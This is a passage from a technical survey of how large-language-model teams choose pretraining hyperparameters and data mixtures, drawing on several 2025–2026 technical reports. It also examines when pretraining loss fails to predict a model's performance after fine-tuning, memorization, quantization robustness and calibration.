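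*Engram* (2026) comes closer to describing regular use. It presents a system that gives agents a memory of past tuning results. The paper draws on the developers' experience of tuning production models and includes tests in which agents tune an advertising model. The developers warn that results from a model too different from the current one can lead an agent to choose worse settings.

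## Which choices technical reports attribute to search and which to convention

Companies that release large models often publish a technical report listing the training settings, and some of these reports also explain where the values came from. The explanations fall under the four cases described earlier: a default the team inherited, a value a person chose after looking at tests, a value a formula or search computed, and a value a program changed during the run.

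The table below sorts the pretraining choices of four mixture-of-experts projects. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) covers XS.2, a coding model with 33 billion parameters. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (June 2026) covers a base model with just under a trillion parameters. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, by Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), covers a model with 400 billion. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two models, Flash with 284 billion and Pro with 1.6 trillion. "Not stated" means the account of pretraining gives no reason for the value, even if it gives the value.

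| Setting | Laguna XS.2 | MAI-Base-1 | Trinity Large | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Computed by a fitted law, then rounded down | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Batch size | Not stated | Not stated | Person, for hardware throughput | Growth inherited from V3, size not stated |
| Schedule shape | Person, after proxy tests | Person, after tests (final rate only) | Person, to ease a later stage | Not stated |
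| Weight decay | Not stated | Person, by argument | Not stated | Not stated |
| Optimizer constants | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Initialization | Not stated | Inherited, except a tested change to attention | Inherited from a published study | Not stated |
| Depth-to-width ratio | Not stated | Inherited, adjusted for hardware | Not stated | Not stated |
| Number of experts | Person, apparently after proxy tests | Person, after tests | Person, for throughput and capacity | Not stated |
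| Data mixture | Computed, near a manual starting point | Computed, with people narrowing the field | Made by another company, method not stated | Not stated |

More than half the entries are "not stated", but some of those values may still have come from a search. For example, Microsoft AI set the two constants that control Adam's running averages to 0.95 and 0.925 without explaining why. The usual values are 0.9 and 0.95, so the team probably tuned its own.

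DeepSeek used a peak learning rate of 0.00027 for Flash and 0.0002 for Pro. The formula it published in 2024 gives 0.00028 and 0.00023 for the compute these runs used, counting only active parameters. DeepSeek may still use something like that formula, or the similarity may be a coincidence. The companion formula for batch size gives 28 and 43 million tokens, but the actual batches grew to 75.5 and 94.4 million.

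A stated reason can also be vague. Poolside adopted its schedule after "targeted ablations", tests that change one thing at a time. A program may have compared final scores under a fixed rule, or someone may have looked at two curves and preferred one.

### Conventions and their origins

Hugging Face advises teams to start from a proven model and change only what they have tested. It says that Llama 3 started from Llama 2 and Kimi K2 from DeepSeek-V3, and that teams inherit training settings along with the architecture. The clearest case is the AdamW constants, which are the same in Llama 1, 2 and 3 and DeepSeek's first three generations. DeepSeek-V4 keeps the beta values of 0.9 and 0.95 for the parts of the model that still use AdamW.

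When many reports agree on a value, then, they may all be repeating one old decision, though it may still have been a good one. Sirovatka and colleagues relied on other people's experiments when they chose to draw Trinity's initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.5/√d, where d is the model's width. They roughly followed a published study that recommends √(2/(5d)), which is about a quarter larger, and they note that their formula gives DeepSeek-V3's value of 0.006 at that model's width.

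The same convention can also cover a different amount of data as models grow. Most teams warm up the learning rate over a fixed number of steps, often 2,000, whatever the model's size. Trinity Nano, the smallest model in its family, and Trinity Large both used 2,000 steps, but because their batch sizes differed, that was about 34 billion tokens for Nano and about 200 billion for Large. Microsoft AI instead warmed up over 12 billion tokens, only about 90 steps at its batch size.

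Teams have even found ways to keep old learning rates after changing the optimizer. Of the four, all but Microsoft AI now use Muon for most weights. Muon adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, and its raw updates differ in size from AdamW's, so a learning rate tuned for one doesn't suit the other. DeepSeek rescales every Muon update to a typical entry size of 0.18 so that it can reuse AdamW's learning rate. Poolside also rescales, mainly to keep weight decay equally strong across the model. In its early tests without rescaling, experts began to collapse after about 450 billion tokens, and training eventually diverged.

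Sirovatka and colleagues decided against this rescaling. They multiply each matrix's learning rate by √max(1, outputs/inputs) and report that the best base rate then carries over between widths. But they used a base rate of 0.001 for the two smaller Trinity models and 0.0008 for Trinity Large, and they don't explain the difference. They may have lowered it as a precaution or because of an unpublished test.

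Reports from the second half of 2026 do not necessarily explain more of their choices. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published in September, describes training on 45 trillion tokens with a fixed batch size of 100.6 million tokens, where V4-Flash had used a growing one. The learning rate stays at 0.00026 until 28 trillion tokens, falls until 40 trillion and then stays level. The report gives no reason for the new batch size or for either turning point.

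### Learning rates from a formula

Poolside's learning rate is the best-documented case of a computed setting. The team trained models of four sizes, with 0.3 to 2.2 billion active parameters, at six learning rates and five training lengths from 30 to 480 billion tokens. The batch size was 8 million tokens throughout. For each size and length, they fitted a parabola to the losses to find the best rate, then fitted a power law to those best rates:

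η = 10^4.488 · N^(−0.4639) · D^(−0.2661)

N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. XS.2 has 3 billion active parameters and trained on about 30 trillion tokens, so the law gives 0.00032. Its batch was three times as large as the sweep's, so the team multiplied that value by √3 and got 0.00055.

They then used 0.0005 "to leave a small safety margin". The formula almost entirely determined this value, but a person made the final choice, much as Hugging Face's team passed over the best-scoring rate for SmolLM3. The formula had to extrapolate to more than 60 times the data of the longest run in the sweep.

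When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it said a technique called MetaP let it reliably set per-layer learning rates and initialization scales, and that the chosen values transferred across batch size, width, depth and number of training tokens. The announcement included no formulas or experiments, so outsiders could not tell whether MetaP was a version of maximal update parametrization or how well it worked. Mlodozeniec and colleagues later published rules for transfer across the same four dimensions.

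OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report cites the muTransfer paper but doesn't say whether GPT-4 used the method. OpenAI also withheld the model's size, architecture and training details, and the leading closed laboratories have generally disclosed little about such choices since. The table therefore leans toward companies that publish their weights or want to explain their methods, and practice at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could be quite different.

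### Microsoft's ladder

Microsoft AI describes the most systematic use of scores. It tests changes on a "ladder", a series of models of increasing size built with the same recipe. The number of layers, L, determines the rest of the architecture, including the width, which is L × 256/3. The smallest model has 12 layers, a width of 1,024 and 365 million active parameters. The largest has 78 layers, a width of 6,656 and 35.6 billion active parameters.

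Within an experiment, every model trains on the same number of tokens per active parameter, usually 100 to 200 in architecture tests. The main run used about 860, to get a smaller model that takes less compute to run.

To compare a change with the baseline, the team first fits a curve to the baseline's losses:

L = f(C) = A · C^(−α) + E

C is the training cost, E is the loss that would remain however much the team spent, and A and α are fitted constants. If a changed model reaches loss L′ at cost C′, its efficiency gain is

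EG = f⁻¹(L′) / C′, where f⁻¹(L′) = (A/(L′ − E))^(1/α)

The numerator is the compute the baseline would need to reach the same loss. If the changed model reaches that loss with 10²¹ arithmetic operations and the baseline would need 1.3 × 10²¹, the gain is 1.3, meaning that the baseline needs 30% more compute. A gain of this size can correspond to a small difference in loss. If α were 0.1, the change would have to lower the part of the loss above E by only about 2.6%.

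The team computes the gain at several sizes, because improvements often shrink as compute grows. The team adds each accepted change to the baseline for the next comparison. The ladder also led the team to an unusual choice, a dropout rate of 0.15. The procedure resembles the keep-or-revert loop of autoresearch, except that people propose the changes and decide what to keep.

Teams also choose how to measure training efficiency. The final model alternates between expert layers and ordinary ones. The team also tested a version with experts in every layer, one of them shared by all tokens. Its average gain was 1.03 when they counted arithmetic operations, slightly better than the alternating design. The gain was 0.82 when they counted training time on their own hardware, and they kept the alternating design.

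The team chose the number of experts only partly by score. Compared with 256 experts, 512 gave a gain of about 1.19 and 1,024 gave about 1.35. Although 1,024 scored best, the team chose 512 to balance quality against the efficiency of training and use.

*Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, presents an architecture similar to DeepSeek-V3's, adjusted according to scaling-law experiments. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), the team raised the number of experts from 256 to 384 after finding that more experts at the same compute consistently lowered validation loss. That trend has no best value, so another constraint, such as memory or the cost of running the model, must have made them stop at 384. In its announcement, Moonshot AI attributes the model's smaller number of attention heads to efficiency on long texts.

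*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model built by training K2 further, so it inherited K2's expert count without a new decision. The next generation, K3, has 896 experts and uses 16 for each token. *Kimi K3* (2026) puts the model's scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times K2's, but that figure combines the effects of the new architecture and "refined training and data recipes", without isolating the contribution of better tuning.

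### Who decides what a good data mixture is

A data mixture is the share of training text drawn from each source. Microsoft AI had hundreds of sources, too many to weigh by hand. To illustrate why choosing a mixture is difficult, its team trained 183 models on 61 mixtures at three model sizes. The best mixtures formed a Pareto front, where lowering the loss on web pages meant raising the loss on code, and vice versa. A search can't choose among these mixtures until someone decides how much each loss matters.

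The team used a weighted sum of five losses as its target. The weights are 0.5 for coding, 0.175 each for STEM and math, 0.1 for general knowledge, and 0.05 for multilingual text.

Each term averages losses on held-out texts, scaled against a fixed reference model, and together the terms cover nearly 40 test sets. Lower is better. STEM here excludes mathematics, which has its own term. People chose the five weights to reflect their priorities for the finished model, mainly coding and reasoning. They used losses because putting every candidate through post-training would have cost too much.

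The weights can change which mixture is chosen. For example, a new mixture might lower the coding loss by 0.02 and raise the STEM and general-knowledge losses by 0.03 each. Under Microsoft's formula, the target changes by −0.01 + 0.00525 + 0.003 = −0.00175, so the new mixture is chosen. With equal weights of 0.2, the target would rise by 0.008 and the old mixture would be kept.

The team then sampled mixtures around a baseline and used them to train several thousand small models with up to 4 billion active parameters. With enough results, a program can predict the target for untried mixtures and search for the lowest prediction. This saves a lot of compute if the best mixture for small models is also the best for large ones.

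### A mixture that won small and lost large

That assumption failed in an earlier generation of models. The team had prepared two mixtures, one that was about half code and another that gave much more weight to STEM text. As expected, the STEM-heavy mixture did better on held-out STEM text in small runs. The team also ran checks at intermediate sizes, then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture for about 20 trillion tokens, changing only the source weights.

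The STEM-heavy model had the lower STEM loss early in training, but the curves crossed about halfway through, and the code-heavy model finished lower.

Microsoft AI's explanation centers on two high-quality STEM sources with many near-duplicates and little variety. They made up 11.8% of the STEM-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the code-heavy one, or about 2.4 trillion and 60 billion tokens out of 20 trillion. The team suspects that a small model could learn a lot from these sources but a large one would gain less.

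This explanation is plausible, but the team presents it as a hypothesis. A third run of the STEM-heavy mixture without the two sources would have tested it. The crossing also came partway through a single run, so training length probably matters as well as model size, but either way this is a clear case of scale error.

The team changed its procedure afterward. It grouped the sources into about ten categories and alternated between adjusting the shares within one category and adjusting the shares of whole categories. No source could repeat more than eight times. People picked a few promising mixtures, retrained models on them with 2.8 times the compute, and chose the best one. At that point the best mixture no longer changed with scale.

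A factor of 2.8 is a modest check, though, because going from 4 to 35 billion active parameters at a fixed number of tokens per parameter takes about 75 times the compute. The real run also used more tokens per parameter than most of the tests.

The final mixture was 54.6% code, 15.8% STEM, 5.4% math and 14.9% general web text, with the rest from PDFs, books and other multilingual text. It used only 0.5 trillion of the 8.1 trillion tokens available in the last group and repeated the math text more than five times on average. These proportions came from the search, but they broadly follow the weights people had put in the target. For the next stage of training, the team raised STEM and math to 35%, with 55% code and 10% for everything else, and tuned the weights within those groups.

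### Automatic and manual mixtures

Poolside used a smaller search. For Laguna M.1, its earlier and larger model, people had designed the mixture by hand, and the team later concluded that it repeated some valuable sources too often. For XS.2 it built a program called AutoMixer. Each round trained about 60 models with half a billion parameters on different mixtures of more than 50 groups of data. The program fitted one predictor fⱼ for each ability, such as coding or general knowledge, and then looked for the mixture x that maximized

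Σ wⱼ · fⱼ(x) − λ · KL(x‖x₀)

The wⱼ are the weights of the abilities. The second term penalizes distance from x₀, a mixture people had designed, and a separate limit kept x within a fixed distance of x₀. These restraints matter a lot, because 60 results are very few for estimating the effects of more than 50 shares, and predictions far from the tested mixtures would be unreliable. AutoMixer therefore mainly improves a mixture that people proposed.

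In a test on a 3-billion-parameter model, the new mixture raised the score on one coding benchmark by 43% relative to the manual mixture. It also raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test the search had not used, by 39%, so the program had not simply fitted its own benchmarks. The score on ARC-C, a set of grade-school science questions, fell by 6.8%, which Poolside found unsurprising given its chosen objectives.

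Hugging Face chose SmolLM3's training data mixture by hand in 2025. In past projects it had tried two automatic methods, DoReMi and RHO-LOSS, but they mostly gave larger datasets more weight and did no better than careful manual tests. For SmolLM3, the team tested five ratios of two large web datasets on the full 3-billion-parameter model, training on 100 billion tokens for each ratio, and chose equal parts.

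The share of code was harder to attribute to either search or convention. Scores on English benchmarks fell noticeably with 25% code and were no better with 10% than with none. A search for the highest English scores would have given the team no reason to include code, but it included 10% because it wanted a model that could program.

Poolside has also started using AI agents to design and run experiments, monitor training runs and analyze the results, and expects them to do more over time. It gives no example of a setting that an agent chose. The team admits that, before XS.2, it had made some decisions about M.1 "implicitly rather than deliberately".

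### Values that change during the run

None of these companies describes a program that changed the learning rate, batch size or data mixture in response to scores during pretraining. When these settings changed, the change was either planned or made by a person who intervened. For example, Sirovatka and colleagues raised Trinity Large's batch size from 101 million to 134 million tokens to improve throughput, after training on 4.9 trillion tokens. Before the last phase, they also added a buffer that mixes documents more thoroughly, because it had done so well in small tests that they didn't want to wait for the next model.

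The closest thing to the fourth case is the set of biases that balance the load across experts. The router, which assigns tokens to experts, adds a bias to each expert's score. In the standard method, a program counts the tokens each expert received after every step, then raises the bias of experts below the average by a fixed amount and lowers the bias of those above it. DeepSeek sets that amount to 0.001.

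Trinity Large's first runs had unstable routing, and Sirovatka and colleagues suspected the fixed amount, since a bias close to the right value keeps jumping past it. They made the change depend on the size of the imbalance:

change = 0.0005 · tanh(2v)

Here v is the expert's shortfall as a fraction of the average. An expert that is 10% short gets an increase of about 0.0001, and one that receives no tokens gets nearly 0.0005. The program then centers the changes around zero and smooths them over time. The full run had no loss spikes, but the team had made other changes for stability, so this rule may be only part of the reason.

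A large model has thousands of these biases, and nobody picks them by hand. But the rule that sets them uses only the number of tokens each expert receives, not whether the model is improving, and people still chose the constants 0.0005 and 2.

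## What pretraining loss does not show about a model

Companies that leave a pretraining setting to a search nearly always compare the runs by loss. Tuning this way is safe if three things are true:

- Loss on held-out text ranks base models in the right order.
- The order stays the same after post-training.
- Models with the same loss are also alike in ways that nobody measured, such as how much training text they can recite.

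### How well loss ranks base models

Yandex fitted its laws for learning rate and batch size, as is usual, to the loss on documents held back from the training corpus. The team then tested the predicted batch size on benchmarks. If it is close to the best one, a run with half that batch and a recalculated learning rate should do no better. They trained one model with a batch of 16 million tokens and a learning rate of 0.00078, and another with 8 million and 0.00055, each on 2 trillion tokens.

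With the smaller batch, the mean benchmark score rose from 63.98% to 64.44%, with significant gains on 10 benchmarks, a significant loss on one and no clear difference on 48. At the team's 5% threshold, about three of the 59 benchmarks would show a significant difference by chance alone, so the improvement is probably real, though small.

To find the cause, Yandex ranked its models by loss and by mean benchmark score, then compared the rankings. Agreement was 42% when loss was measured on held-out training documents, 87% on selected web pages, 93% on benchmark data and 94% on selected code. The team does not define this score. If it is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, 42% is slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

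The figures are high partly because of how the team chose the data. It selected the code datasets because loss on them agreed with programming benchmark scores, and loss on benchmark data is naturally related to benchmark scores. A stricter test would select the texts using one group of models and measure agreement on another.

The average loss over a training corpus can mislead. Suppose mathematics makes up 5% of the held-out tokens, and a new setting lowers the loss on mathematics by 0.04 but raises it by 0.003 on everything else. The average loss rises by almost 0.001 (−0.002 + 0.00285), so the search rejects a setting that made the model clearly better at mathematics.

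Changing the validation text also changed the learning rate that the law recommended. On the original held-out documents, the best rate at a batch of 33 million tokens was 0.00051. Averaging the predictions from several of the better texts gave 0.00082, about 60% higher. The law's choice of learning rate therefore depended heavily on which validation text people chose. Yandex did not train two full models that differed only in this rate, so the effect of the correction is unknown.

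A change in hyperparameters can also raise some benchmark scores while lowering others. In the 2-trillion-token comparison described earlier, the new hyperparameters raised the overall mean by half a point, but individual scores changed much more. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice exam questions, the English score fell from 60.9% to 56.8%, while the Russian score rose from 57.2% to 59.3%. The score on a set of Russian mathematics exercises rose from 64.9% to 69.5%.

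The overall mean weights factual knowledge, mathematics, programming and exam questions equally. If programming counted for half, as coding does in Microsoft AI's target, and the other three shared the rest equally, the new hyperparameters would have lowered the mean from 73.07% to 72.99%. A team with those priorities would therefore have chosen the wrong settings by relying on the loss, even if the loss agreed perfectly with the equally weighted mean.

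Good evidence also supports held-out loss. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how to pretrain models when compute is plentiful and text is scarce. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on repeated passes over just 200 million tokens, and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes on validation loss alone. The best weight decay for the largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1.

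The researchers selected their recipes before running any benchmarks, so they could not have tuned to the benchmarks by accident. The models with lower loss also made fewer errors on three sets of science and common-sense questions. An ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged, did best. It beat the best model trained without the extra weight decay by about 9% on average.

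But the losses that Kim and colleagues compared were far apart. They estimate that, on this much data, the standard recipe can reach about 3.75, the recipe with tuned weight decay 3.43, and ensembles 3.17. Losses several tenths apart are easy to rank, but late in tuning developers often choose between settings whose losses differ by a hundredth or less, as in Yandex's comparison of two batch sizes, where the benchmark difference was under half a point.

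Even in this study, the weight decay and number of passes that gave the best single model did not give the best ensemble. Members trained with twice as many passes and half the weight decay each overfitted more, but together they lowered the estimated loss of a very large ensemble from 3.34 to 3.27.

### Whether the ranking survives post-training

A base model with a slightly higher loss can become the better model after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues trained five groups of models that differed within each group only in weight decay. They then fine-tuned each model on six sets of worked reasoning problems, covering mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension among other subjects. The table gives the best weight decay by each measure, with the amount of training in tokens per parameter:

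| Model | Tokens per parameter | Lowest pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The last row matters most for current practice, because developers now train far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. At 140 tokens per parameter, the default weight decay of 0.1 gave a loss of 2.6088, compared with 2.6208 at 0.3 and 2.7064 at 1.0. Both models with higher loss did noticeably better than the default after fine-tuning, although the model with a weight decay of 1.0 had averaged only 56% accuracy on ordinary benchmarks before fine-tuning, against 61% for the default.

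This row is based on only four models, and the one with a weight decay of 0.1 came from an earlier project, so it may differ from the others in more than weight decay. The evidence at 20 tokens per parameter is stronger because Han and colleagues repeated that test with three pretraining learning rates and, separately, with 27 combinations of fine-tuning settings. Higher weight decay in pretraining consistently gave better results after fine-tuning. The match for the 4-billion-parameter model is less informative because the researchers tried only weight decays of 0, 0.1 and 1.0 at that size.

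They call this effect plasticity, meaning how readily a model learns something new. They found three changes with more weight decay that could explain it. A linear classifier could read the topic or sentiment of a text more accurately from the model's internal features, the attention matrices became simpler, and the gap between training and validation loss shrank. The experiments show that weight decay causes the better fine-tuning results, but not which of these changes, if any, is responsible.

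Han and colleagues also fine-tuned the models for safety, using 20,000 general instructions mixed with 300 to 2,000 safety examples. They then gave each model 100 harmful requests and used a reward model to rate the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 4. Models pretrained with more than the default weight decay again learned the intended behavior better. Because every request was harmful, the test cannot show whether those models also refuse harmless requests more often.

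The researchers do not recommend a high weight decay for every model. Their largest model had 4 billion parameters, and they did not test reinforcement learning. They suggest that in very large models trained for many steps, a much lower pretraining loss may matter more than plasticity.

Microsoft AI reports a related choice at a much larger scale. It lowered the learning rate from a peak of 0.0002 to a minimum of 0.00002, a tenth of the peak, though it considers a hundredth more common. The team kept the higher final rate because it improved results after reinforcement learning. The sweeps behind Step Law suggest that a high final rate raises pretraining loss somewhat, but Microsoft AI gives no figures for the effect on either pretraining loss or results after reinforcement learning.

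Training longer can also improve a base model while making the fine-tuned model worse. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% lower on standard reasoning questions. It performed at the level of a model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

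Their explanation is that longer training makes the weights more sensitive to change. Write P(D) for the base model's perplexity on general text after D tokens and S(D) for the increase that fine-tuning causes. The finished model then has a perplexity of

P_final(D) = P(D) + S(D)

P falls as training goes on, more and more slowly, while S keeps growing. The total is lowest where the two rates of change cancel. With invented numbers:

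| Training tokens | Base perplexity | Increase from fine-tuning | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 16.0 | 1.0 | 17.0 |
| 2 trillion | 15.2 | 1.4 | 16.6 |
| 3 trillion | 14.8 | 2.1 | 16.9 |

The OLMo checkpoints all came from one run, so the later ones had lower learning rates, which could have caused some of the effect. Springer and colleagues removed this problem by training small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens each, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then either added random noise to the weights or fine-tuned the models. The same amount of noise, or the same fine-tuning learning rate, did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Larger changes to the weights also made the turning point come earlier.

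The harm from overtraining did not appear in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and the 1-billion-parameter model got worse somewhere beyond 2,300. It is therefore unclear whether larger models resist overtraining or had not yet reached the point where they get worse. A developer can also reduce the damage by fine-tuning with a lower learning rate, but the model then learns less from the new data.

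Loss can mislead in the same way after the stage that follows pretraining. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models in three stages, for example on general web text, then on text about music, then on chemistry. They varied how much of the music text was included in the first stage. All the models had nearly the same loss on music after the second stage, but those with more early exposure had forgotten less after the chemistry stage.

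The researchers then fixed the total amount of music text and changed only how they divided it between the first two stages. Saving all of it for the second stage gave the lowest loss on music right after that stage, but moving some into the first stage gave better retention at the end. A search that compared models right after post-training would have chosen the wrong division. This experiment varied the timing of data rather than an optimizer setting, and the models had at most 1 billion parameters. Feng and colleagues also found that dropout during post-training helped models keep what they had learned, so ordinary hyperparameters can affect retention too.

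### What can differ at equal loss

Two models can have the same average loss but very different weights. *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an optimizer meant to find weights that lie close to good solutions for each source of training text, on the theory that such weights should also suit new tasks.

Ordinary training computes the gradients for several small batches at the same weights, adds them up and takes one step. Nexus makes a copy of the model and updates it after every small batch, so each gradient reflects the steps before it. It then passes the copy's total movement to AdamW in place of the usual gradient. For K small batches with losses Lᵢ and an inner learning rate γ, this approximately minimizes

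γ Σ Lᵢ − γ² · (K − 1)/(4K) · Σ cos(∇Lᵢ, ∇Lⱼ)

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different batches. The cosine is close to 1 when two batches push the weights in the same direction, so the second term rewards weights at which the batches agree. A larger γ gives agreement more influence relative to the loss.

The researchers tried four values of γ on a model with 3 billion parameters, keeping every other setting the same:

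| Optimizer | Pretraining loss | Average loss on benchmark text | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.606 | 1.633 | 37.1% |
| Nexus, γ = 0.01 | 1.598 | 1.623 | 38.2% |
| Nexus, γ = 0.04 | 1.600 | 1.612 | 39.5% |
| Nexus, γ = 0.10 | 1.602 | 1.609 | 40.2% |
| Nexus, γ = 0.40 | 1.622 | 1.629 | 37.7% |

The setting with the best benchmark score is 0.10, which a search on the benchmark-text loss would select. A search on pretraining loss would select 0.01, which scores two points lower.

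Individual benchmark scores in this study are much less reliable than the averages. In the main comparison, with γ at 0.10, Nexus raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 44% to 59%. It lowered the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 32.8% to 29.6%. When the researchers switched to a cosine schedule, the GSM8K gain disappeared, and AdamW scored 60% to Nexus's 59%. The AdamW model's GPQA score fell to 23.4% when they trained it for twice as long. The average loss on benchmark text was steadier, and Nexus lowered it by 0.030 both with the cosine schedule and in the longer run.

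Most optimizer changes probably have no such hidden effect. Chen and colleagues also compared AdamW with Muon and found almost the same downstream loss at equal pretraining loss, so Muon's better benchmark scores seem to come entirely from its lower pretraining loss. Nexus with Muon did worse on downstream tasks than Nexus with AdamW, which limits the use of Nexus for now.

**Memorization.** A model that recites its training text can leak private or copyrighted material, and several hyperparameters affect how much it leaks. *TRAP* (2026) measures the leakage of private information under different learning rates. On one of its datasets, MedCase, models trained at a lower rate leaked less at every level of training loss. Even when training loss had reached zero in every run, models trained at the lowest and highest rates still differed by 0.3 to 0.4 on a leakage score based on the model's probabilities.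 The size of the effect depended on which leakage score was used.

In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), models with 1 billion parameters repeated less training text word for word when trained with smaller batches. The difference was greatest for passages that had appeared more than 32 times in training. For a fixed amount of compute, smaller batches mean more steps, so the experiment does not separate the effect of batch size from that of the number of steps.

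The effect of weight decay seems to depend on model size. In the 1-billion-parameter models of Han and colleagues, more weight decay narrowed the gap between training and validation loss, a sign of less overfitting. But *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that weight decay causes less forgetting as models grow. The paper separates the influences that strengthen or weaken a memory during training, and in the largest models weight decay slightly favored memorization on average. A team that chooses a high weight decay for plasticity therefore cannot assume that it will also make a large model forget.

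Memorization can also lower validation loss if the held-out text resembles text that the model has seen many times. Microsoft AI checks for this before the second stage of training. For each source, it measures how much of the recent fall in validation loss comes from tokens with a loss below 0.01, meaning those the model gives a probability above 99%. If the loss on a source fell by 0.05 and these tokens account for 0.03 of that, the share is 60%. Sources with a high share get a stricter limit on repetition. The measure also picks up repetitive text, such as boilerplate, but it does distinguish between equal falls in loss that come from different kinds of tokens.

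**Quantization.** Developers often quantize a finished model, storing its weights with fewer bits so that it takes less memory to run. This rounding loses some accuracy, and how much depends on how the model was trained. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) examined open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. They found that validation loss and quantization error diverged once the learning rate decayed, largely regardless of the amount of training data.

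Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained their own models on up to 100 billion tokens and found that changing the training hyperparameters can reduce the damage from quantization. A schedule tuned only on the loss of the unquantized model can therefore be a poor choice for a model that will be quantized. The result also suggests that some of the damage earlier work attributed to large amounts of training data may come from the learning rate.

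**Calibration.** A model is well calibrated if answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. Calibration affects loss, but two models with the same loss can differ in calibration. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. Model A always gives its answer a probability of 70% and is right 70% of the time, so its average loss is 0.61. Model B always gives 90% and is right 77% of the time. Its loss is also 0.61, but it is badly overconfident. Model B might be the better choice for taking an exam, but not for a user who relies on its stated confidence. Neither Han and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report calibration, so we can't tell from their experiments whether weight decay or Nexus changes it.

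**Safety.** There is little evidence about safety. Han and colleagues' safety fine-tuning test shows that a pretraining setting can affect how well safety training works, but the test did not hold pretraining loss equal. It also covers only answers to openly harmful requests, not behavior such as deceiving a user or misusing tools.

### Which loss to use

Microsoft AI knows of these problems, including the data mixture that was better in small runs but worse in a large one, and still defends evaluating base models by loss. One reason is that loss takes less computation to measure than many benchmarks, which require a model to write long answers and in some cases a second model to judge them. Computing the loss on an existing text uses the same operations as training and doesn't require the model to generate any text, so the team can run every test on every experiment.

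Its other main argument is that benchmark scores on base models often depend on trivial details of format. A multiple-choice test requires a model to answer with a letter, which base models often learn to do only at a surprisingly large size. One mathematics benchmark requires the final answer in a special box, and one programming test mixes two ways of marking the end of a line. A small change in the training data can alter how a model handles such details and change its score without changing what it knows. Yandex similarly found that mathematics scores changed substantially with the length of the worked examples in the prompt.

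The two companies disagree only partly, because both measure loss on selected text instead of relying on a random sample of the training corpus. Microsoft AI's nearly 40 test sets include code from private projects, worked solutions commissioned from experts, and conversations between people and earlier models. It removes these texts from the training data and uses one tokenizer for all the models, so that their losses are comparable. Yandex replaced held-out training documents with code, web pages and benchmark text chosen for their relevance. The *Nexus* results are consistent with this approach, since the loss on benchmark text indicated the right value of γ when the pretraining loss did not.

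The fairest guide to a model is its loss on text that resembles what the finished model should write and is absent from the training data, weighted according to what people want from the model. Public benchmarks are a risky source of such text. Microsoft AI found copies of nearly all of them on GitHub, often with solutions, and their presence in training data had already produced odd results in its experiments.

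Even a well-chosen loss does not measure how errors build up over a long answer. When loss is measured, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, so one mistake cannot lead to another. Microsoft AI counts this as an advantage because it reduces noise. But a reasoning model has to continue from its own mistakes. Suppose a solution takes 1,000 tokens and any wrong token ruins it. A model that gets each token right with a probability of 99.9% succeeds 37% of the time, and one with 99.95% succeeds 61% of the time. Their losses on the solution differ by only 0.0005 per token. Real models can often notice and correct an error, so the true gap in success rates is probably smaller, but a tiny difference in loss can still accompany a large difference in how often a model succeeds.

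It therefore makes sense to use loss to discard clearly worse settings, and to compare the last few candidates after a short round of supervised fine-tuning, which needs far less compute than full post-training. The largest reasoning dataset that Han and colleagues used has 395,000 examples of at most 2,048 tokens each. Three passes over it total at most about 2.4 billion tokens, roughly 1% of the 210 billion on which they trained their longest-running models.

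Yandex already does something like this for tasks in which a model uses tools. It gives all the base models the same supervised fine-tuning before testing them, and reports that important differences between pretraining experiments are visible before any reinforcement learning. It is less certain whether those differences predict how the models rank after a full round of reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI says that finding the pretraining metrics that best predict later performance is an open problem.

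## Tuning reinforcement learning from feedback against reward scores and judge win rates

Hyperparameter searches for reinforcement learning from feedback usually compare runs by a reward model's score or a judge's win rate. The reward score is a flawed way to compare runs because training optimizes that same score. Testing on new prompts doesn't solve this, since the same reward model still grades the answers.

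### The reward model and the KL penalty

Write r(x, y) for the reward model's score for an answer y to a prompt x. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, which developers fit to pairs of answers with one marked as better, the probability that y wins against y′ is

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 points means 88%.

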